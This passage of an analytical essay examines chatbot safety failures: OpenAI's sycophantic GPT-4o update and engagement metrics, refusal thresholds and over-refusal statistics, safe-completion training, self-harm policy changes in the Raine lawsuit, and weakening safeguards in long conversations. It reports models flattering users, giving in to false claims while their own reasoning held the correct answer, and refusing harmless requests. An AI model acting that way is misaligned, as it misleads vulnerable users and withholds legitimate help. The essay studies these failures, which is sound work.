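Lambert thinks the episode was a training and evaluation error. He rejects the view, common among his acquaintances in AI, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He argues that researchers habitually trust what they can measure, and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of encouraging measurements to weigh against a feeling that something was wrong. People who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He also notes that heavier use raises OpenAI's costs. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update fits his explanation too, but it followed a public outcry, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done without one.

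Lambert's informants train models, and the people who choose between finished models may have other priorities. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the April update, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected at the time that usage should not matter. By April 2025, the reporters write, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. A researcher could therefore ignore retention while building a version that a product team later chose partly because it retained users.

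The case that OpenAI put growth first relies heavily on its later actions. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute their account of the message to four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals" in a memo quoted by the Journal. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had declared an earlier "code orange" in the spring to deal with sycophancy.

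These messages show that OpenAI kept pursuing user growth and training on user signals after it knew what could go wrong, but they do not show why it released HH six months earlier. The strongest evidence about that decision is OpenAI's admission that it put users' positive reactions above its testers' doubts. The company has since said that it should have given those doubts more weight. Families who have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o accuse it of prioritising engagement over safety, but the admission is also consistent with an honest belief that users' reactions showed the model was better. Whatever its motive, OpenAI could have delayed the update, so the release counts as a design cause.

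### OpenAI's case for "healthy engagement"

The misjudgement was more reasonable if a return visit is good evidence that a chatbot helped, as OpenAI argues it is. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), published that August, says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people come back each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A spokeswoman described the aim to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "healthy engagement".

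The argument has some force, because a person who gets bad advice about a lab result or a broken script has a reason to try another product, and a subscription business depends on customers who stay satisfied for months. A return visit also reflects more of a user's experience than a thumbs-up pressed seconds after a flattering reply. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published right after the rollback, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

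But people also return to a chatbot because they depend on it, and the metric counts those visits the same way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and Altman restored the old model for paying customers. One user told him to take people's strong bonds with GPT-4o "as a measure of success". The protest shows that some people were satisfied over the long term, but not that the attachment was good for them. If the man who wants to stop his medication returned every day to a chatbot that approved of his plan, his visits would improve the chatbot's score on this metric.

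HH is a problem for OpenAI's argument because, by the employees' account, it did better on return rate, yet the company withdrew it within days. The short test may have picked up novelty that would have worn off. Even so, OpenAI got no warning from the return rate when it had to decide whether to launch. It would be safer to use the return rate as one measure among several, and to let a test for sycophancy or dependence block a launch however high the return rate is.

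### Changes to launch review, and later results

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, reliability and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on testers' impressions or rough measurements even when A/B results looked good. Under that policy, it could have stopped HH. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, let volunteers try some updates early, and publicly announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

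OpenAI also changed its training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. The card does not make clear whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader looks for. OpenAI still uses user preferences, training the router that picks which GPT-5 model answers partly on which responses users prefer.

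OpenAI developed an October 2025 update with more than 170 mental health experts. By the company's own measures, the update reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. By November, OpenAI had made tests of mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard review before launch, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It had also started counting harmful replies during A/B tests, but warned that the counts are imprecise because such replies are very rare and the tests are small.

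The launch of GPT-5.1 was a mild test of the new review. Both versions did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on the fixed test of emotional reliance. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the more conversational version, the A/B test also suggested a decline, with low confidence. OpenAI launched both and said it was investigating, so a worse score on one of the new tests does not automatically stop a launch. The decision was easier to defend than the one in April because the decline was small, Instant still did better than the August 2025 chat model, and OpenAI published the result.

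OpenAI's tests have since come closer to the conditions in which harm occurs. OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 would give unsafe replies in practice, based on the mix of conversations people had had with an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from long conversations in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and every reply is checked against OpenAI's policies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure the failure rate in everyday use.

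Independent results are less reassuring. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who never gives up a false belief. The simulated user argued with each chatbot for up to 25 turns on each of 100 questions with a false premise. The team counted a failure only when the chatbot asserted the falsehood outright as its own view, or had not known the right answer at the start.

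| Model | Failed within 5 turns | Failed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra resisted best of the four models but still failed on most questions by the end of the 25 turns. A five-turn launch test would have missed more than half of its failures. However, few real users argue for 25 turns. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of verdicts. Tang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so their figures cannot show how much OpenAI has improved since April 2025.

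## Judging where the refusal threshold was set

A sycophancy test does not show whether a developer has also changed how readily its chatbot refuses requests, so a loosened refusal rule could still be a cause in the medication case. To check this, an investigator has to find out what sets the refusal threshold, how often the chatbot errs in each direction, and why the developer made any change.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

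To teach refusal, developers first use SFT, in which the model imitates replies that decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Reinforcement learning then adds a safety reward for refusing or complying correctly. Both steps need a label for each request, and the model may learn a cruder rule than the one behind the labels. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that resembles a violent one. Stronger safety training tends to produce more refusals of such questions. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods do little to explain why models refuse harmless requests even when every training label was correct. Deliberate refusal training can therefore lead to over-refusal that the developer did not intend.

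Training can also use written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI discards the unsafe answers, removes the policy from the prompts and trains on what remains, so that the new model learns to apply the rules from memory. Changing the wording of the policy can therefore change the training data.

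Filters add their own threshold. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who are not logged in. The filters missed some replies they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the company also sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to its reasoning models. The threshold for the same message can therefore depend on who sends it and which model answers.

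Developers have good reasons to want fewer refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Needless refusals are also bad for business. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) gives companies that build on OpenAI's models broad latitude, on the expectation that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market".

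### The cost of moving the threshold

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests on sensitive subjects, and 1% of them are risky. The developer can choose a strict setting, which refuses 90% of the risky requests and 10% of the harmless ones, or a loose setting, which refuses 70% and 2%.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests refused | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Risky requests missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
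| Harmless requests refused | 99,000 | 19,800 |

Loosening the setting spares 79,200 people a needless refusal and misses 2,000 more risky cases. If $q$ is the share of risky conversations, $\Delta f$ the fall in the refusal rate for harmless requests and $\Delta m$ the rise in the miss rate for risky ones, loosening lowers the total cost when

$$\frac{\text{cost of one miss}}{\text{cost of one needless refusal}} < \frac{(1-q)\,\Delta f}{q\,\Delta m} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.08}{0.01 \times 0.20} \approx 40$$

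The loose setting is better only if one miss does less harm than about 40 needless refusals. That may be true when the question is about locks and might help a burglar, but it is very hard to believe when the user is suicidal and refusing would have protected them.

The break-even figure depends heavily on how common risky conversations are. It would be about 400 if only 0.1% of conversations were risky, and below 8 if 5% were. A developer that uses one setting for all its products may therefore be too strict in a coding tool and too loose in a companion app. Even a good system looks inaccurate when risky conversations are rare. Under the strict setting, only about one in twelve refusals is justified (9,000 of 108,000).

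Developers can see needless refusals more easily than misses, where the chatbot gives dangerous help. The 99,000 people whom the strict setting refuses for no reason can press thumbs-down at once, while someone who gets dangerous help may be pleased with it. Meta's team saw a similar problem when its reward for hearts penalised valid refusals. A company that adjusts its threshold by user ratings will tend to loosen it, even if nobody there has decided that misses matter less.

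A developer can also reduce both errors by making the model better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares training methods on the same starting models. Training with SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection against harmful requests. Models trained with R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. Models trained with the paper's own method refused harmful requests at a high rate and made fairly few needless refusals. Switching between SafeChain and R2D is roughly like moving the refusal threshold, whereas the paper's method made the models better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

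### When refusing is the harmful response

The calculation counts every refusal of a risky request as a success. That is reasonable when a stranger asks for help with a weapon, because the refusal withholds something dangerous. But a person who says they want to die may not be asking for information at all, and in that case answering "I can't help with that" denies them attention without keeping anything dangerous from them.

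The calculation should include the harm of turning such a person away. If a needless refusal counts as 1, a miss as 60, and turning away someone at risk as 30, the total harm is 429,000 at the strict setting and 409,800 at the loose one, so the loose setting is better. If turning away people at risk did no harm, the strict setting would be better, with a total of 159,000 against 199,800.

The result changes again if the chatbot responds supportively to the at-risk people it recognises, which reduces the penalty for each from 30 to 5. The total penalty is then 204,000 for the strict setting and 234,800 for the loose one. A developer whose chatbot responds well to people in distress can reasonably set it to flag distress more readily, because flagging someone no longer means refusing to help them.

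Few people dispute that a chatbot should engage with a user who mentions suicide. Human crisis services ask callers directly about suicide, listen, and stay on the line while they connect them with help. In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives a sample message from a user who says they might kill themselves, and marks three replies as violations. In the first, the chatbot says it is not comfortable and changes the subject. In the second, it offers cheerful generalities, and in the third, it says it is not a therapist and gives a helpline number. *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, accepts that a chatbot must withhold harmful details, but warns that someone who gets only prohibitions and template replies may conclude that they cannot talk about the subject there, and so face more danger outside the chat.

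The forum post is one person's opinion, and much of the clinical input that companies cite is hard to assess from outside. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that clinicians validated the company's decision to focus on psychosis and mania. Neither statement compares how people fared after a refusal with how they fared after a supportive reply. Crisis services are also an imperfect guide, because a trained counsellor can notice that a call is going badly and get help. Staying in the conversation is safer than refusing only if the chatbot's later replies are good, and its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

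Refusal also doesn't apply to the man with the pills, because his message contains no request. The chatbot needs to respond to his good news and tell him what may happen if he suddenly stops taking the pills.

### Training for safe completions

OpenAI's alternative to choosing between helping and refusing is the safe completion. Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, describe the weakness it was meant to fix. They asked o3, a model trained to refuse, for technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same details. The model had learned to judge the apparent intent of the request rather than the danger of its own answer.

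In the new method, SFT teaches three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful a response is, $h$, and another scores how well it complies with the safety policy, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

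$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wellbeing in another way, such as suggesting something safer. The invented scores below show which kinds of replies score highest under the formula.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
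| General answer without the dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the scores were added, a very helpful answer could make up for a severe violation. Multiplying them prevents this, because a safety score of zero makes the total zero. A mild violation can still outscore a fully safe answer, as the last row shows. The threshold therefore still exists, but the developer now sets it through the safety grader, whose scores for borderline answers determine how far the model will go.

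OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity at the same time. Under the old policy, the model was to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. Under the new one, it should consider whether its response would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still decline if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

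Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training and giving both about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the team thinks the extra failures were probably less severe. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the other model's.

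People outside OpenAI then compared the two models' answers to 2,000 of the prompts, without seeing the company's policy. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Among the released models, reviewers judged 90% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model safe, compared with 85% of o3's, but those two models differ in much more than safety training.

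The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Counting unsafe answers would not have shown this improvement.

The prompts covered illegal activity, erotic content, hate, and private information but not self-harm, so none of these results applies to a person in crisis. OpenAI reported separately that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but many things changed between those models, so the improvement cannot be credited to this method alone. The method would not necessarily stop a chatbot from praising the man's plan. If the safety policy does not cover praise for stopping a medication, the reply gets full marks for safety, and a helpfulness grader that scores encouragement highly will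 reward it.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025), an outside test using prompts that combine images and text, found safe completions much rarer than OpenAI's results might suggest. The GPT-5 family did best, yet averaged only 7.9% safe completions. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest version, reached 12.9% but was the least stable under small changes to the inputs. The larger models mostly still either refused or complied. These figures do not contradict OpenAI's, because images may be harder than text and the two tests define success differently, but they do suggest that safe-completion training had not generalized far beyond the kinds of prompt it used.

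Some researchers would rather leave the refusal threshold where it is and improve the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts the model while it is running so that a refusal includes an explanation and a constructive alternative. For a user in crisis, these additions might matter more than where the threshold is set.

### Measuring both errors

A refusal rate alone cannot show whether a threshold is well placed, because a model that refuses mainly harmful prompts may refuse as often as one that refuses many safe ones. XSTest, one of the first benchmarks for over-refusal, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench, a later benchmark, contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, as well as some harmful ones.

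Al Hasan and Biswas ran these and two other benchmarks on 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives OR-Bench results for five of them.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two errors were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The trade-off still applies when a developer moves the threshold of one model, but models also differ in how well they recognise risk. Qwen-2.5-7B recognised it well and made few errors of either kind, while Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. If a developer defends a high rate of harmful compliance as necessary to reduce refusals, critics can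 therefore point to models that kept both rates low.

Both errors stayed fairly stable from one generation of a model family to the next. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that post-training goals shape refusals more than size or architecture does, which would mean the threshold depends largely on the developer's choices. However, they tested only a few generations per family, and models in a family share much besides those goals.

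Harmful compliance is more dangerous than needless refusal, and harder to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, whose ratings largely matched on needless refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A company can therefore report a precise fall in needless refusals next to a very uncertain figure for the harm that came with it. Results also varied with the group a prompt attacked. The worst result came from Airavata, which gave unsafe replies to 9% of prompts about people with mental disabilities.

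These models are old, and no leading commercial chatbot runs on them. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested newer ones, including 18 frontier models, on questions about biology. On questions that could serve either research or harm, all three versions of Claude Opus refused every time. DeepSeek R1 never refused outright, but it sometimes gave only part of an answer. Among the models that refused fewer than half of these questions, some often gave partial answers and others rarely did, and refusal rates don't capture this difference. For the models that often gave partial answers, only about a third of those answers came with a safety explanation, so many may have been incomplete for other reasons. A refusal rate of 100% is also ambiguous, because working biologists could have asked some of those questions.

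Recent benchmarks are designed to resolve this by varying the user's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses sets of three prompts about roughly the same task, one harmless, one ambiguous and one malicious, to test whether a model adjusts how much help it gives. It also describes Health-ORSC-Bench, which applies similar labels to healthcare questions and distinguishes between a full answer, a partial answer and safety education. Such a test could separate a chatbot that warns the man about stopping medication suddenly from one that refuses to discuss it.

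### OpenAI's changing rules on self-harm

The most contested change to a refusal rule is in OpenAI's instructions for how ChatGPT should respond when users talk about suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI, alleging that it removed protections to keep people talking. The published rules support part of this account and contradict another part.

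OpenAI's early guidelines for ChatGPT, dated July 2022 and updated that December, told the chatbot to decline requests for inappropriate content (Fortune, 2023). *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes the instruction for self-harm: "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" How blunt this rule was depends on what it covered. Other entries quoted by Fortune apply to content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or promotes hate. If the self-harm entry followed that pattern, it applied to requests for content promoting self-harm rather than to someone confiding suicidal thoughts.

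OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. Under the draft's rules, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". A separate passage on mental health tells the assistant to make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation".

The February 2025 revision kept both instructions and strengthened the second to "never change or quit the conversation". It moved the ban on encouraging self-harm into a chapter about taking extra care in risky situations, separate from the list of disallowed content. In October 2025, five days after the Raine family filed an amended complaint, OpenAI published a broader version of the ban. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also covers delusions and mania, and tells the model to respond supportively to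 indirect signs of danger, such as a user saying that everyone would be better off without them. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that call for extra care with self-harm. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes these principles, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

| Date | Published instruction on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
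| May 2024 | Never encourage or enable it; offer support and resources; do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | The same ban, now in the chapter on risky situations; "never" change or quit the conversation |
| October 2025 | The ban also covers delusions and mania, and the model should respond to indirect signs of risk |
| December 2025 | Extra care for users under 18 |

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, argues that OpenAI came to see refusals as an interruption that weakened users' dependence and shortened their time on the platform. It says the May 2024 draft made engagement the main instruction and safety the secondary one, and the February revision removed suicide from the forbidden subjects. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Ostrovsky that the two instructions contradict each other and that contradictory rules will cause problems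 in a computer.

The documents rank the ban on enabling self-harm above the advice to stay in the conversation. In the May 2024 draft, the ban is a rule that neither users nor developers can override, while the advice is a default that they can override. The February revision likewise gives the ban its highest level of authority and the advice on mental health a lower one. The instructions are also compatible, since a person can keep talking with a friend in despair without helping them hurt themselves.

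The complaint's account of February 2025 is weaker still. A *News Alert* (2025) from the family's lawyers contends that ChatGPT was allowed to help with suicide as long as death was not imminent. The word "imminent" comes from a different rule, about preventing real-world harm. OpenAI had kept its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, as Ostrovsky also notes, and that ban had no such condition.

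The family is right that OpenAI stopped prescribing a bare refusal and told the model to stay in the conversation. But "never" leaving is a strong requirement for a product whose replies may get worse as the conversation goes on. OpenAI could have told the model to stay while trying to bring in another person. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring one-click contact with emergency services and messages to a trusted friend, so it evidently considered such measures feasible by then.

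OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to "shift into supportive, empathic language". If so, the May 2024 draft mostly described an existing practice. There is some support for this in the draft, where OpenAI said that parts of it came from guidance already used in training, though the document itself had not yet been used. But OpenAI made the claim about 2023 on the day the Raines sued, and it has not published the training guidance from that period.

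The date a rule was published does not show when the chatbot changed. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document. The lawyers point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and that a growing share contained self-harm language. His use could have risen for many reasons, and the figures do not show that the model he was using had been updated to follow the revised text.

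OpenAI's motive remains unclear. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, asked the company why it had changed the guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. OpenAI responded with a statement describing its current safeguards and answered neither question. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* reported that OpenAI eased ChatGPT's safeguards in February 2025 after users complained that they were too restrictive. That suggests OpenAI wanted to reduce friction in general, but the user requests mentioned in the February Model Spec were for erotica and gore. The complaint's opening account of the rule changes quotes the published rules but no internal message about engagement.

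### Evidence that a company loosened the threshold to reduce friction

An investigator with access to the company's records should first establish when the company revised its instructions to raters, trained a model on them, adjusted a filter and released the result. If the chatbot's behaviour changed before the instructions did, or only months later, the instructions are probably not the direct cause.

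The next step is to run the versions from before and after the change on the same risky and harmless conversations, and count the harmful answers and the refusals of harmless requests. For self-harm, testers have to judge whether each reply withheld dangerous help, recognised the person's distress and pointed to someone who could assist, rather than simply count refusals.

| Needless refusals | Missed or mishandled risky cases | Most likely explanation |
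|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | The developer loosened the threshold |
| Fall | Fall or stay level | The model became better at judging risk |
| Stay level | Rise | Something else changed, such as a reward for agreement |

The middle row can hide a loosened threshold. If a new model judges risk better but also has a looser threshold, misses may stay level even though it would have missed fewer at the old threshold. The developer can check this by running the new model at several thresholds, but outsiders usually cannot.

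Paired error rates show that the threshold moved but not why, so the investigator also needs the reasons people gave when they approved the change. A memo in which clinicians warn that refusals drive suicidal users away would support the charitable reading of OpenAI's rules, while a memo with a tally of sessions lost to refusals would support the family's. A company may have had both reasons, in which case its measurements before the launch would matter. A team worried about people in crisis would have checked how they fared, whereas a team concerned only about frustrating users could have just counted complaints.

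If the chatbot in the medication case was following something like the February 2025 Model Spec, the written rule probably didn't cause the response. Under that spec, the model should recommend qualified help on medical questions where appropriate, and avoid normalising harmful behaviour in conversations about mental health. To check whether the threshold moved in practice, the developer could compare how the old and new versions respond to people giving up a vitamin and people giving up an antidepressant. If the new version cautions both groups less often, the developer probably loosened a general setting. If it is still overcautious about the vitamin but congratulates people on stopping the antidepressant, the threshold is a poor explanation, and the developer should examine the reward more closely.

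## Checking whether the failure was already known and left unfixed

Whichever part of the system produced a harmful response, the developer may have seen the same failure before. For example, if the man's chatbot praises his plan only after weeks of conversation, earlier tests may have shown that its replies get worse as conversations get longer. In that case, the praise would be an instance of a known failure mode.

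A company can leave a known weakness in place without anyone deciding to ignore it. Average scores hardly change when a failure affects few users, and a five-message test can't reveal a problem that takes a hundred messages to develop. Even when staff notice the problem, they may put off fixing it if it isn't a reason to delay a launch.

OpenAI reported signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT 14 months before it added the problem to its standard tests for new models. In its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, the company described early testers who had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with lines such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI called for "continued investigation" and promised further study, but emotional reliance was not one of the four kinds of risk that could stop a release: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and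 autonomous action by the model.

### How many people a rare failure can reach

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
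|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures count people who showed possible signs, not people ChatGPT harmed, and any group of 800 million will include many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons. OpenAI also warned that its detection system produces false positives and that small differences in measurement can substantially change such low rates.

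The true number at risk could also be higher. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that chatbots' constant validation endangers people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A person in a first episode may have no diagnosis to alert their family or the company that runs the chatbot.

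The newest posts do not show whether these rates have fallen. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the October rates, that would mean 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI gave no new rates then or in its May 2026 post on sensitive conversations. An opinion piece, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, had already criticised the October figures for lacking any comparison with earlier periods.

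Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of users in general and 10% of the 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and an update raises the second rate to 50%. The chatbot would mishandle another 224,000 vulnerable people a week, but the failure rate across all users would rise by only

$$0.0007 \times 0.40 = 0.00028$$

or about 0.03 percentage points. To see the change, the developer has to score these users separately. The same problem arose in the simulated training by Williams and colleagues, where standard tests missed a model's mistreatment of 2% of users.

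### Why long conversations are a weak point

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages offers an answer that violates OpenAI's safeguards.

Long conversations can be more dangerous even if the safeguards never weaken, because they give the chatbot more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a five-reply conversation has about a 5% chance of containing a failure and a 100-reply conversation has about a 63% chance. The safeguards have weakened only if the chatbot is more likely to fail late in a conversation than it would be early on in the same situation.

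This complicates the results from Tang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Terra failed on 25% of questions within five turns and 65% within 25. If it had kept giving in on a quarter of the remaining questions every five turns, it would have failed on $1-0.75^5$, or 76%, within 25 turns. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that Terra weakened. However, questions dropped out of the test once Terra gave in, and its firmness on the rest could hide some weakening.

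Weakening better explains another of their results. When the simulated user's question rested on a stereotype, Terra never gave in within five turns, but it had given in on 10% of questions by the 10th turn and 20% by the 25th. The most direct evidence about crises comes from Moore and colleagues, who found that a model discouraged self-harm less often after a long message history.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training covers some kinds of pressure better than others. Developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, but they don't give them comparable training in defending a fact against a persistent user. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 21% of the stereotype questions and 74% of the factual ones by the 25th turn. By the same reasoning, a model whose safety training consisted mainly of short exchanges could be unprepared for long ones.

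The conversation may also draw the model away from its usual role as an assistant. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which emotionally vulnerable conversations had this effect and made harmful replies more likely.

A model may also give in to a user while still producing the right answer in its reasoning. In one of Tang and colleagues' conversations, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted until the twelfth turn, then agreed. In its written reasoning, it identified agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among models with visible reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the examined cases where the model gave in, depending on the model and type of question. Forgetting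 the facts therefore cannot explain most of these failures, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused a reply.

Sometimes the chatbot fails to connect a message with an earlier one. A question about medication doses may look routine unless the chatbot takes into account that the user mentioned suicide the night before. OpenAI addressed this problem in May 2026 with "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

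### Do newer models still weaken?

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in more ordinary conversations. A simulated user sent five messages, for example to ask for help with a complaint about a colleague, and reacted to each reply. A conversation counted as a failure if the model gave unjustified agreement, praise or advice at any point. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The team favoured scenarios that had already defeated another model, so everyday failure rates are probably lower.

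In the study, 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would have fallen there if they were spread evenly. Sycophancy does seem to build up during a conversation, but less than the 94% figure alone suggests.

A test can also be too easy because the user's messages are fixed in advance. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of Tang and colleagues' factual questions within five turns when the user followed a script, and on 50% when the user adapted to its replies.

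Neither benchmark concentrates on people in crisis. *MindEval* (2025) is a public benchmark for multi-turn mental health support that compares AI judges' scores with psychologists'. OpenAI has also built private tests. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

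These two results can't come from the same test, because a score of 95% can't rise by half. The 2026 test was presumably harder. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and far more people would get an unsafe reply in the first case.

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The later evidence shows improvement, but the newest models still fail more often than one would expect from their first replies.

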